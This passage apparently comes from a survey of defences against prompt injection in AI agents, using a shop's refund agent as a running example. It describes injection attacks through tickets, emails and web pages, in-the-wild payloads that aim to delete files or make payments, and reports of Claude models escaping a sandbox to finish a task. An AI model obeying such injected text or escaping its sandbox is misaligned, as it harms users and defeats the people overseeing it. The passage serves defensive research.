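| Rules updated, every expansion approved | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| A person reviews the initial rules and every expansion | 0% | not reported |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In the third row, software approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. Automatic approval removes the guarantee of monotonic confinement, so the best-known Progent results, 1.0% and 3.9%, measure how well an LLM writes rules, not how well that confinement works. Updating the rules still helped, presumably because many updates narrow them. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real approver would have had few decisions to make.

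Most failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate to zero. Shi and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on the LLM that updates the rules, and attack success rose only marginally. A small independent test by Narisetty and colleagues found no increase.

They excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different hotel. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, so these attacks need no extra permission and no rule about permissions will stop them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so harmful text in the agent's answer gets through, and that its guarantees depend on hand-written rules, which are easy to get wrong.

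### Labels that spread with the data

Progent's rules don't record where an argument came from. A £40 refund passes whether the agent took the figure from the shop's order records or from the ticket. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that records this by attaching provenance labels to messages, tool results and arguments.

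Each label has two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. The labels form a lattice, which means that they have an order and a rule for combining any two of them. The combining operation is called a join and written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

{staff, customer} ⊔ {staff} = {staff}

If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. A reply based on an order record and an internal fraud note can therefore be shown only to staff.

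Code can't trace a value through a language model as it can through ordinary arithmetic, because any part of the model's input may have affected any part of its output. Fides therefore labels a model's output with the join of the labels on everything the model has read. If the main model reads the ticket directly, all its later tool calls are untrusted, as Biba's rules lower the integrity level of a program that reads low-integrity data.

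Before each tool call, the orchestrator checks the labels against a policy. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the choice of tool and every argument must be trusted. For a message, every recipient must be among the permitted readers.

### A refund worked out from the ticket

Suppose a customer paid £60 for a set of three mugs and writes that one arrived broken. The agent works out a refund for one mug:

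```
price   = £60     from the order record     T
mugs    = 3       from the order record     T
broken  = 1       from the ticket           U

amount  = £60 × 1 ÷ 3 = £20
label of the amount = T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

issue_refund(4127, £20)
label of the call   = T (choice of tool) ⊔ T (ticket number) ⊔ U (amount) = U
```

The policy requires T, so the orchestrator refuses the refund even if the customer is honest and £20 is the right amount, because the label records only who could have influenced the number. Marking the choice of tool as trusted is also lenient, since the agent would normally decide on a refund after reading the ticket.

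Fides uses the Dual LLM pattern selectively to avoid refusing nearly everything. The orchestrator replaces a tool result with a name only when the result is less trusted than what the main model has already read. It can do this field by field, so the main model can read the order record while the ticket text stays hidden. The main model can then query a quarantined model for an answer of a specified type, or read the hidden text itself. If it reads the text, its later tool calls are untrusted.

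Costa and colleagues add the type of answer to the label, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text. The shop's policy could accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer on whether a refund is due but still require a trusted amount. The agent could then refund the full £60 shown in the order record, even if the customer was lying about the damage. If the shop wants to refund only one mug, an employee has to endorse the £20.

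On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Fides without policy checks reduced that to 21, and with the checks on, none succeeded. But none succeeded against an ordinary agent with labels and checks either. The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding data helped the agent get more work done under them, as these completion rates without an attack show:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
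|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, Fides's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points higher when both used o1, an early reasoning model. Fides did worse on travel tasks with GPT-4o. The policy allowed many of the travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent could use them freely, while Fides still had to work with hidden values, which GPT-4o often mishandled. Many of the refusals in banking were intended, because the tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions.

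The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a developer has no list of future attacks to work from. The confidentiality guarantee covers only data that moves directly into a tool call. Someone who can see which tools the agent called, and in what order, may still infer something about the private data that influenced those choices.

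### Checking each value against trusted sources

Prompt Flow Integrity, Kim and colleagues' defence, also separates trusted from untrusted sources and hides untrusted content from the planning model. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that hiding content can itself cause harm. In one simulated task, the user asked the agent to email login keys to Alice and to look up her address in the inbox. Prompt Flow Integrity had hidden every correspondent's address, so the model made one up and sent the keys there.

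ROPE lets the model read everything. It checks the sensitive arguments of any tool that changes something or sends data out, such as the recipient of an email or a payment. For most of these, the proposed value must appear, complete, in a text from an accepted origin. ROPE recognises three such origins:

- the user's request and account identity;
- content from an authenticated source that the request names, such as an email whose sender the mail system has verified;
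- protected fields in the user's own records, such as past orders.

Before the task begins, an LLM that reads only trusted input sets where each argument's value may come from. In the login-key task, it fixed the recipient as Alice's real address, and the email went there. The later checks use ordinary text matching and don't involve the LLM. For instance, a record that lists account 14127 doesn't permit a payment to account 4127.

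ROPE and Fides can reach different results for the same refund. Suppose the shop's rule for ROPE is that refund amounts must come from the order record. A refund of £60 passes because that figure is in the record, even if a hostile ticket caused the model to propose it. A refund of £20 fails because that figure is not in the record, even if the agent calculated it entirely from trusted numbers. Fides would treat an amount calculated that way as trusted, but it would block the £60 refund if the model had read the ticket. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that, with ROPE, an attacker can steer the agent towards an accepted value that is wrong, and that calculated numbers are hard to check by origin.

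On AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plans as it learns more, ROPE reduced attack success with GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%. An attack that adapted to the defence had little more success. Without an attack, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, 46.7% with no defence, 15.0% with Prompt Flow Integrity and 6.7% with Progent. The figures for the other two defences come from a competitor's tests, but Progent's low score is plausible because rules derived from the opening request can exclude tools that the agent only later discovers it needs.

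Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 51 attacks got past ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which involves no tool call. In 21, it was in text sent to a recipient the user had chosen, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague. The other seven exploited requests in which the user had let a sensitive value come from a source that an attacker could edit.

The results also depend on which LLM sets the rules. Every argument has a default rule that people have reviewed, but the LLM may override it for a given task. Over the 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two default rules, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and attack success rose to 5.8%. When Ma and colleagues discarded every override that loosened a default, attack success fell to zero with all four LLMs tested, but with the three cheaper ones the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks.

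### Approvals that work only once

A correct decision offers little protection if the agent can run something different afterwards. Jing studied this problem in agents that run commands and edit files, using the accounting principle of separation of duties, which says that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. A planner drafts each action. A gate made of ordinary code allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate or the person has approved, and an auditor reviews the log.

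The agent can submit an action as a typed form, with an operation from a fixed list and full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to interpret command text. The approval applies only to the exact contents of the file that will run, and it expires after one use. Jing added both restrictions after tests found flaws in earlier versions. An early version approved a description of the action, so the agent could swap the file before it ran. A later version accepted the same approval twice. Rechecking the file immediately before running it raised the block rate for post-approval attacks from 61.3% to 90.3%.

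The main test used 117 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules by expressing it in a different form.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| Rules that match the text of the command | 43.6% |
| Full design | 30.8% |
| Full design inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

There are many ways to write a command that deletes a file, and rules about command text miss some of them. This relates to the first requirement of a reference monitor, because the gate checks every command but doesn't recognise every deletion. The operating system is better placed to do so, and a sandbox restricts which files a program can change, however the command is written. With the sandbox, 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%) failed because it allowed changes in fewer folders than the gate did.

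The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 relevant attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect (7.6%), but they weren't always the ones expected from the model. One deleted a file outside the permitted area, because the sandbox prevented such deletions on only one of the computer's disk volumes. The system has only 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, few enough for a person to read in full, but the tests uncovered four defects that reviewing the design had not. Developers who want to rely on a reference monitor therefore need to test it with attacks as well as read it.

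### When every action is a click

Rules based on tool names work best when a tool's name indicates what it does. A web agent's main tool is a click, which might buy a product, reply to a review or reset a password, depending on what is clicked. To predict the effect of a click, the checking system has to interpret the page, parts of which may have been written by strangers.

Browsers store each page as a tree, and *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure. For every button, link or form field, the system extracts only the chain of elements from the root of the tree to that element. A language model reads that chain and the user's task, and decides whether the task requires the element. A hostile review elsewhere on the page isn't in the chain, so it can't influence the decision.

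Some chains include strangers' text, so the system also works down from the root one layer at a time. It labels each layer before the model sees the next, and it never trusts a layer more than the one above it. This follows Biba's rules, and it works because a heading such as "Reviews" usually comes before the reviews. The stricter of the two decisions applies. Ordinary code then removes or disables the elements that the agent shouldn't use and rejects any click on them.

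To find out how often this could fail, Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 instances of untrusted content on real web pages. Only 1,086 (1.2%) were in the chain leading to something the agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those, something earlier in the chain signaled that untrusted content was coming. The 94 exceptions make up about 0.1% of the sample.

They then tested three kinds of malicious pop-up on an agent running GPT-5.4 mini. The defense reduced the share of attacks in which the agent interacted with the pop-up from 85.5% to 0.7%. Task completion under attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%, while completion without an attack fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Pop-ups are a fairly easy case, because the system can remove all outside advertising when the task doesn't need it. A second benchmark, in which the attacker tries to misuse the site's own features, was less informative because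 the attacks rarely succeeded even without the defense.

Prismata's final check is code, but it enforces labels that come from a language model, which can make mistakes even when no attacker's text reaches it. The system also does not stop fake reviews from influencing which product an agent buys if the user asked for the best-reviewed one. Villa and colleagues regard fake reviews as a problem for the sites that host them, as they were before web agents existed.

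## The case for assuming failure and limiting the damage

Every defence described so far has failed in some way. Paid attackers still beat OpenAI's trained model on some tasks, an attacker can steer a CaMeL program into the wrong branch, and Jing's checker had defects that only testing exposed. People who favour limiting the damage expect such failures to continue. They accept training and action checks, but would also build the agent so that a ticket that gets past every defence can do the shop little harm.

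Companies that sell agents accept that defenses can fail. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that engineers cannot solve the problem once and move on.

David C tells developers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model has. An injection could then do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. For the support agent, the developer should ask what would happen if the customer who wrote the ticket could issue refunds. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges. The rule resembles Biba's integrity rules, but David C uses it to decide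 which tools to connect in the first place. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a bad use for an LLM.

Limits on an agent's authority also work whatever the cause of the failure. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* advises designers to assume that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. Anthropic makes a similar point in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes: if credentials never enter the agent's sandbox, no attacker, user or inventive model can take them from it. But these limits don't protect the agent's role or the priority of its instructions. A ticket might change both, and the limits would only restrict what the agent could do next.

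### Two rules for combining abilities

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. External communication is easy to overlook, because any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, even if it only loads an image. A single tool can also supply all three. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues written by strangers, read private code and publish changes that exposed that code.

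Willison lists attacks of this type that researchers reported against more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left. These fixes are some evidence for limiting damage, since they didn't depend on making the model harder to fool. But users who connect tools from several vendors can recreate the dangerous combination, and no single vendor can prevent that.

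Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond stolen data. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in the same session, the agent shouldn't run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them. Because property C includes changing state, the rule also covers fraudulent payments and deleted files.

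### What the support agent would have to give up

The support agent has all three properties. It reads tickets from strangers, has access to order records and the payment system, and can issue refunds. The shop could restrict any one of the three.

| Property restricted | What the support agent can do | What a hostile ticket can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | Work from complaints that an employee has rewritten | Mislead the employee who rewrites it |
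| B, sensitive access | Answer from the public help pages, with no order records, internal notes or refund tool | Cause the agent to send a false or harmful reply |
| C, action | Read everything and propose a reply and a refund, which an employee must approve | Mislead the employee through the proposal |

Restricting the agent's exposure to untrusted text (A) removes most of the reason for having it. Restricting its access to private data and sensitive systems (B) could work for simple questions. Restricting its ability to change things or communicate externally (C) is closest to the shop's current design, in which an employee approves refunds above a limit. But the Rule of Two is stricter. An employee would have to approve even a £10 refund, because it changes something in a payment system after the agent has read a stranger's text.

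Willison's lethal trifecta rule is less strict about refunds. If an employee reads and sends every reply, and the agent has no other way to contact the outside world, an attacker has no easy way to extract private data. The agent could then keep issuing small refunds automatically, because the rule covers only data theft.

Meta also lets an agent switch properties during a session if the switch prevents an attack from moving from A through B to C. For example, the support agent could read a ticket and search the web for a known product fault. The orchestrator would then permanently disable the agent's outgoing tools before the agent opened the shop's internal notes. Starting a new session also resets the properties, but passing the agent's free-text summary of the ticket into that session would bring the untrusted input back.

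Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule does not cover less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer, and it can fail when a user approves a warning without reading it.

### Treating injection as social engineering

The Rule of Two concerns whether an agent has an ability, but a developer can also limit the harm that ability can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares an agent to a human customer-support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten the worker. The employer expects some of these attempts to succeed, so its software caps the refunds each customer can receive and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would need in the same job and applying them to the agent.

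OpenAI draws this comparison because the most effective attacks it sees increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving someone into misusing their access. In a 2025 example that outside researchers reported to OpenAI, an email posed as routine correspondence about a company restructuring. It claimed that the recipient's assistant had permission to send an employee's details to an outside service. When the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time in testing. That figure covers one attack and one request, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials, so it isn't a general success rate. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

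OpenAI therefore also uses source-sink analysis, an older technique from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The support agent's source is the ticket, and its sinks include the refund tool and outgoing replies. Developers can't predict every deceptive ticket, but they can list the sinks and put controls on each.

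Suppose the shop allows automatic refunds of up to £50, and 1,000 hostile tickets arrive in one day. If the agent resists 99% of them, the expected loss is:

1,000 × 0.01 × £50 = £500

If the attacker finds a message that always works, the loss could reach £50,000. A limit of £300 a day on all automatic refunds would keep the loss to £300 whether or not the attacker finds such a message. However, hostile tickets could use up the allowance, and honest customers would then have to wait for an employee.

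OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after all controls are in place. In one of its examples, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out doesn't remove the agent's access to sensitive records or prevent a leak through another permitted route. The operator would therefore need to restrict what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

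A spending limit also doesn't stop unauthorised purchases that fall within it. In another of OpenAI's examples, which involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a new contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

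### Checking data before it leaves

OpenAI says attackers most often try to make ChatGPT send private information from a conversation to a third party. It says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, though it gives no figures. For the rest, OpenAI uses a check called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to continue.

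OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a way to limit data leaks through web addresses. An address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner can read that text in the server's logs. OpenAI compares the full address with an index of public addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. A list of trusted sites wouldn't be enough, because many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere.

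An address that contains a user's private information is unlikely to be in the index, because the crawler never saw that information. Checking addresses against the index doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack. But it doesn't establish that a page is truthful or safe to read, and it wouldn't stop a fraudulent refund, which doesn't require sending out any private data.

### What Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have built

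The planning model in Chrome's agent reads web pages, and Parker (2025) acknowledges in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that this makes it vulnerable to injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It sees information about the action but no unfiltered web content. Parker says Google based the critic partly on Dual LLM and CaMeL, but those designs keep untrusted text away from the planning model. Chrome's planner reads that text, so a web page can still mislead it, and the critic has to catch any bad action that results.

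Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for each task. In the full design, the agent can only read some sites but can also click and type on others. A gate that isn't exposed to untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. An agent buying groceries, for example, shouldn't be able to open the user's bank account. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still lists the critic and the site limits among Chrome's main protections in August 2026, along with human approval for actions such as payments and mass emails. Neither post gives an attack success rate.

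Microsoft can block the lethal trifecta while an agent is running, instead of removing an ability in advance, using labels from Fides, the system Costa and colleagues described. For example, if a coding agent reads an issue from a public project, which the system labels untrusted, and then code from a private project, which it labels private, the agent can't post to a public page. An agent that works only on public projects or only on private ones can finish without interruption.

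The same labels can prevent leaks when no attacker is involved. In one of Microsoft's examples, the labels stop an agent that is answering a user's emails from sending unreleased sales figures to a curious colleague.

Anthropic relies heavily on restricting the environment around the model. It says that the file and network limits in the Claude Code sandbox contain even a successful injection, so a compromised agent can't steal login keys or contact an attacker's server. But Anthropic also reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, without any attacker telling them to. The sandbox therefore has to withstand escape attempts by a capable model.

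Sandboxes also don't prevent an agent from misusing access it needs for its job, as noted in an August 2026 SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos. The article describes two ways to protect credentials. In the simpler one, the agent writes a web request and a separate program adds the password or key. The model never sees the key, but a misled agent could address the request to an attacker, and the program might send the key there. In the stricter one, the agent can only choose a named operation and fill in its parameters, and a separate program holds the key and makes the request in a fixed form. A hostile ticket then couldn't get the support agent to reveal the payment key, but could still get it to request the wrong refund.

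### Whether products use split designs

The SC Media article says that no mainstream orchestrator has adopted the Dual LLM pattern or CaMeL, including Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. This is true of complete designs that are on by default, but Microsoft had already released an optional one in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Other products separate some of the work.

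| Product | What it separates | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | A quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted results, and the main model sees only their names | Experimental; the developer must turn it on |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Labels on what the agent has read determine which tool calls can run | Experimental; covers selected GitHub tools |
| Claude Code | The web-fetching tool uses a separate context window | Built into the tool |
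| Chrome auto browse | A model that doesn't see raw web content checks each action | Part of the product |

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the Agent Framework feature on 20 May. The feature is the only complete Dual LLM design in the table, but its default is risky. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the system treats it as trusted and public, so an unlabelled ticket would reach the support agent's main model with no restrictions. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled output as untrusted instead.

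The separation in Claude Code is narrower. Its web fetching tool uses a separate context window, which Anthropic's documentation says is meant to keep malicious prompts on web pages out of the main conversation. How well this works depends on what the tool sends back.

### Attacks found on the public web

Google's April 2026 study searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, for common injection phrases. The researchers used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

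Google found that the real attempts included pranks, instructions on how to summarise a page, and efforts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files from the user's computer. Google considered these attempts crude and mostly the work of individuals experimenting. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

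Malicious detections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a small number of pages. The search also missed unfamiliar wording and most social media, and a web archive doesn't include what attackers put in private emails or support tickets.

The security company Forcepoint published its own findings the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint's ten examples included attempts to delete files, obtain a secret key and make a $5,000 payment. Others tried to suppress a page's content or credit it to a particular person. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani argued that the detailed payment instructions were meant for immediate use, not testing, but the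 article reports no agent that made the payment.

These studies count attempted attacks. The attacks on Willison's list are stronger evidence that injection can work against real products, but they were reported by researchers and don't show that customers were harmed. According to SC Media, the best-known cases are still demonstrations, and no company has had a widely recognised, large-scale disaster. Smaller losses could have gone unreported or unnoticed.

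The case for limiting damage therefore rests more on what attackers could do than on known losses. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more capable and attackers can automate more of their work. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since attackers will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal them. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that stopping an agent may not cancel credentials it has already passed to another service, so a shop that finds an attack has to both stop the agent and cancel the credentials.

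### Objections

The SC Media article argues that the agents people most want need all three abilities: reading private data, understanding outside information and taking action. Companies have abandoned trials of agents whose limits made them useless. Meta also expects its rule to suit some valuable uses poorly, such as background work that approval requests would disrupt. It is researching whether other AI systems could give some of the approvals, but a shop that relied on one would again depend on a model's judgement.

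Removing one ability doesn't prevent every attack either. Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, said in June 2026 that researchers had shown attacks that work with only two of the three. The report of his talk in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* doesn't identify the research, but the general point is plausible, because a support agent with no private data could still send a customer a harmful link. Fogel also described attacks in which allowlists helped the attacker, because they had already approved the necessary commands, and cases in which an agent's output changed the boundaries of its own sandbox. He still considers both rules useful for reducing damage.

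The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams and social engineering misleading. One important difference is scale. A lie that fools one support worker may not fool the next, but copies of the same model share many weaknesses, and an attacker can send the same ticket to every shop that uses that model. A refund limit that is safe for a person handling fifty tickets a day may be far too high for an agent handling thousands.

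## Do models keep instructions and data apart under attack?

A shop has to rely more on refund limits and approvals the more often the model itself fails. If a trained model almost always ignored instructions in tickets, the other defences could be fairly light. Much of the evidence that training works came from the people who did the training. Other researchers have since measured how well models rank instructions, both without an attack and against attackers who adapt, and AI companies publish adversarial tests of their own models.

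### Conflicts between plain instructions

A model that can't rank two openly worded instructions is unlikely to do better when an attacker has disguised one of them. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks, each in three versions. The reference version puts every instruction in one user message. The aligned version spreads them over the system message, the user message, the earlier conversation and a tool's output, without making them conflict. In the conflict version, a lower-ranking instruction contradicts a higher one. Comparing the reference and conflict versions helps show whether a model failed to rank the instructions or couldn't do the task at all.

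GPT-4o did best of the 13 models. It averaged 91.9 in the reference version, 91.0 in the aligned version and 70.0 under conflict. Llama 3.1 70B started slightly higher, at 92.3, and fell to 14.0. How far a model fell depended on the kind of instruction, as these averages of the published task scores show:

| Kind of instruction | GPT-4o, reference | GPT-4o, conflict | Six models including GPT-4o, conflict |
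|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about output format | 88 | 50 | 33 |
| Which task to perform | 89 | 72 | 40 |
| Safety rules (guarding a password) | 100 | 94 | 52 |
| Tool use | 92 | 63 | 32 |

Safety rules held up best, while format rules and tool use held up worst. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o's lead probably reflects OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy, which would be evidence that such training helps. Their scoring is harsh in that a model loses points for asking which instruction to follow, although OpenAI's own rules sometimes call for asking.

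Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested only rules about the form of the answer. They took 100 ordinary writing tasks and six pairs of contradictory rules, such as at least 300 words against fewer than 50. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them, which made 1,200 prompts. Given a single rule, the six models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. Given both, they followed the system message's rule 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, averaged over several ways of writing the prompt. Adding a sentence that the model must always follow the system rule helped, but even then the best result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on simple prompts.

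Some failures here satisfied neither the system's rule nor the user's. In one setup, GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction between the two rules in 12% of its answers. Of those answers, 47.9% followed the system's rule, 0.7% followed the user's, and the rest satisfied neither. For a program that needs valid JSON, an answer that satisfies neither rule is as useless as one that satisfies the wrong rule.

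All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, a different team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), tested 13 newer models on a harder version of the problem. An agent may take instructions from a company policy, a project file, a manager and several other agents, which is more ranks than the built-in message roles can express. So they tagged each instruction with a number for its rank, using up to 12 ranks in one task, and put the conflicting instructions in the same message. A coding task might contain one instruction to indent with two spaces and a higher-ranking one to indent with four. None of the 853 tasks contained a disguised attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 42.7%, compared with 39.4% for GPT-5.4 and 33.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

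Those scores understate how often models follow each instruction, because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction. The coding tasks have six winning style instructions on average. A model that followed each one 87% of the time, independently, would pass only about 43% of the tasks (0.87⁶).

Their controlled comparisons are more informative. When they held the number of winning instructions fixed and went from 6 ranks with no conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. When they shifted the rank numbers by up to three without changing their order, which should make no difference, 3.7% to 17.1% of the coding tasks switched between pass and fail. More reasoning helped. GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% on the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% with a lot of reasoning. The developer defines these ranks with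 tags in the prompt, and models have had far less practice with such tags than with their built-in roles. These results are a warning to developers who plan to rely on trust labels they write into the prompt.

### When the conflicting instruction arrives in a tool result

For the support agent, the most important conflict is between the employee's request and the ticket. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who all work at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, tested this type of conflict directly in *IH-BENCHMARK*. They ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 conflicts, of which 499 were between the user and the system message and 1,824 were between a tool result and the user. In some of the tool conflicts, the model chooses its own tool calls in a simulated workplace. One of these simulations has a health support agent, and the stranger's instruction is in the description of a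 support ticket.

The models upheld the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, but upheld the user's request in only 69.6% of conflicts with a tool result. When there was no conflict, they passed more than 96% of both kinds of test. A good score on system-user conflicts is weak evidence of a good score on user-tool conflicts. Grok 4.20, for instance, scored 92.7% on the first and 61.2% on the second.

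The share of tool conflicts in which the model did the right thing varied a lot with what the injected instruction was trying to change:

| What the model should preserve | Average of 32 | GLM 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | 49.8% | 38.0% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| The user's task | 66.6% | 65.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Accurate reporting of the source | 66.7% | 56.8% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
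| Permitted tool arguments | 76.7% | 88.4% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Permitted tool actions | 77.7% | 91.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Confidential information | 80.3% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Format was the weakest category on average and for GPT-5.4. An injected instruction to answer in another language worked more than half the time, while an instruction to close other people's tickets failed 94.0% of the time. McCauley and colleagues chose mostly harmless requests because they wanted to measure how models rank instructions, not how cautious they are in general. The gap between the two results suggests that many models still rely on caution, refusing requests that look damaging and following those that look harmless, regardless of where they came from.

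Format is the easiest thing for a developer to enforce in code. But code can't check whether the model has reported a ticket accurately, and the average for accuracy was only 66.7%.

In conflicts between the system message and the user, the rule that held least often was a ban on using any tools. It held in 53.2% of cases, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one particular tool. An orchestrator that doesn't offer the tools avoids this problem.

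McCauley and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the system message that tool results can't be trusted. A detailed warning raised the average score on tool conflicts from 63.4% to 76.2%, but models with similar starting scores gained very different amounts. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose from 31.6% to 35.2%. The models could usually resist and still do the user's task. In a sample of 10,000 tests that they passed, they completed the task fully in 79.0% and substantially in another 16.8%.

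### Safety rules and the willingness to refuse

Safety rules came out fairly well in these tests, but a model can seem better at following them simply by refusing more often. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

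d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means that it is readier to refuse anything.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, so d′ is about 2.6 and c is 0. A stricter system prompt raises those rates to 97% and 26%. c drops to −0.6, but d′ is almost unchanged at about 2.5, so the model refuses more unsafe requests without getting any better at telling them from safe ones.

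In a study of 13 models, the choice of model made a large difference to d′ (how well a model tells requests it should refuse from those it should answer), while the choice of system prompt mostly moved c (how readily it refuses). Every model refused more readily when the prompt put refusing first than when it put answering first. Stating the rule more clearly made models refuse more without reliably improving their judgement. The requests came from users, not from retrieved pages, and the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) faced only 28 to 30 requests per prompt. Still, a developer who adds a strict refund rule and sees fewer bad refunds should check how many valid refunds were also refused.

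### What the role probes measured

These tests all measure behaviour, so they can't show whether a model misjudged where a sentence came from or judged correctly and obeyed it anyway. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call role probes, to try to find out.

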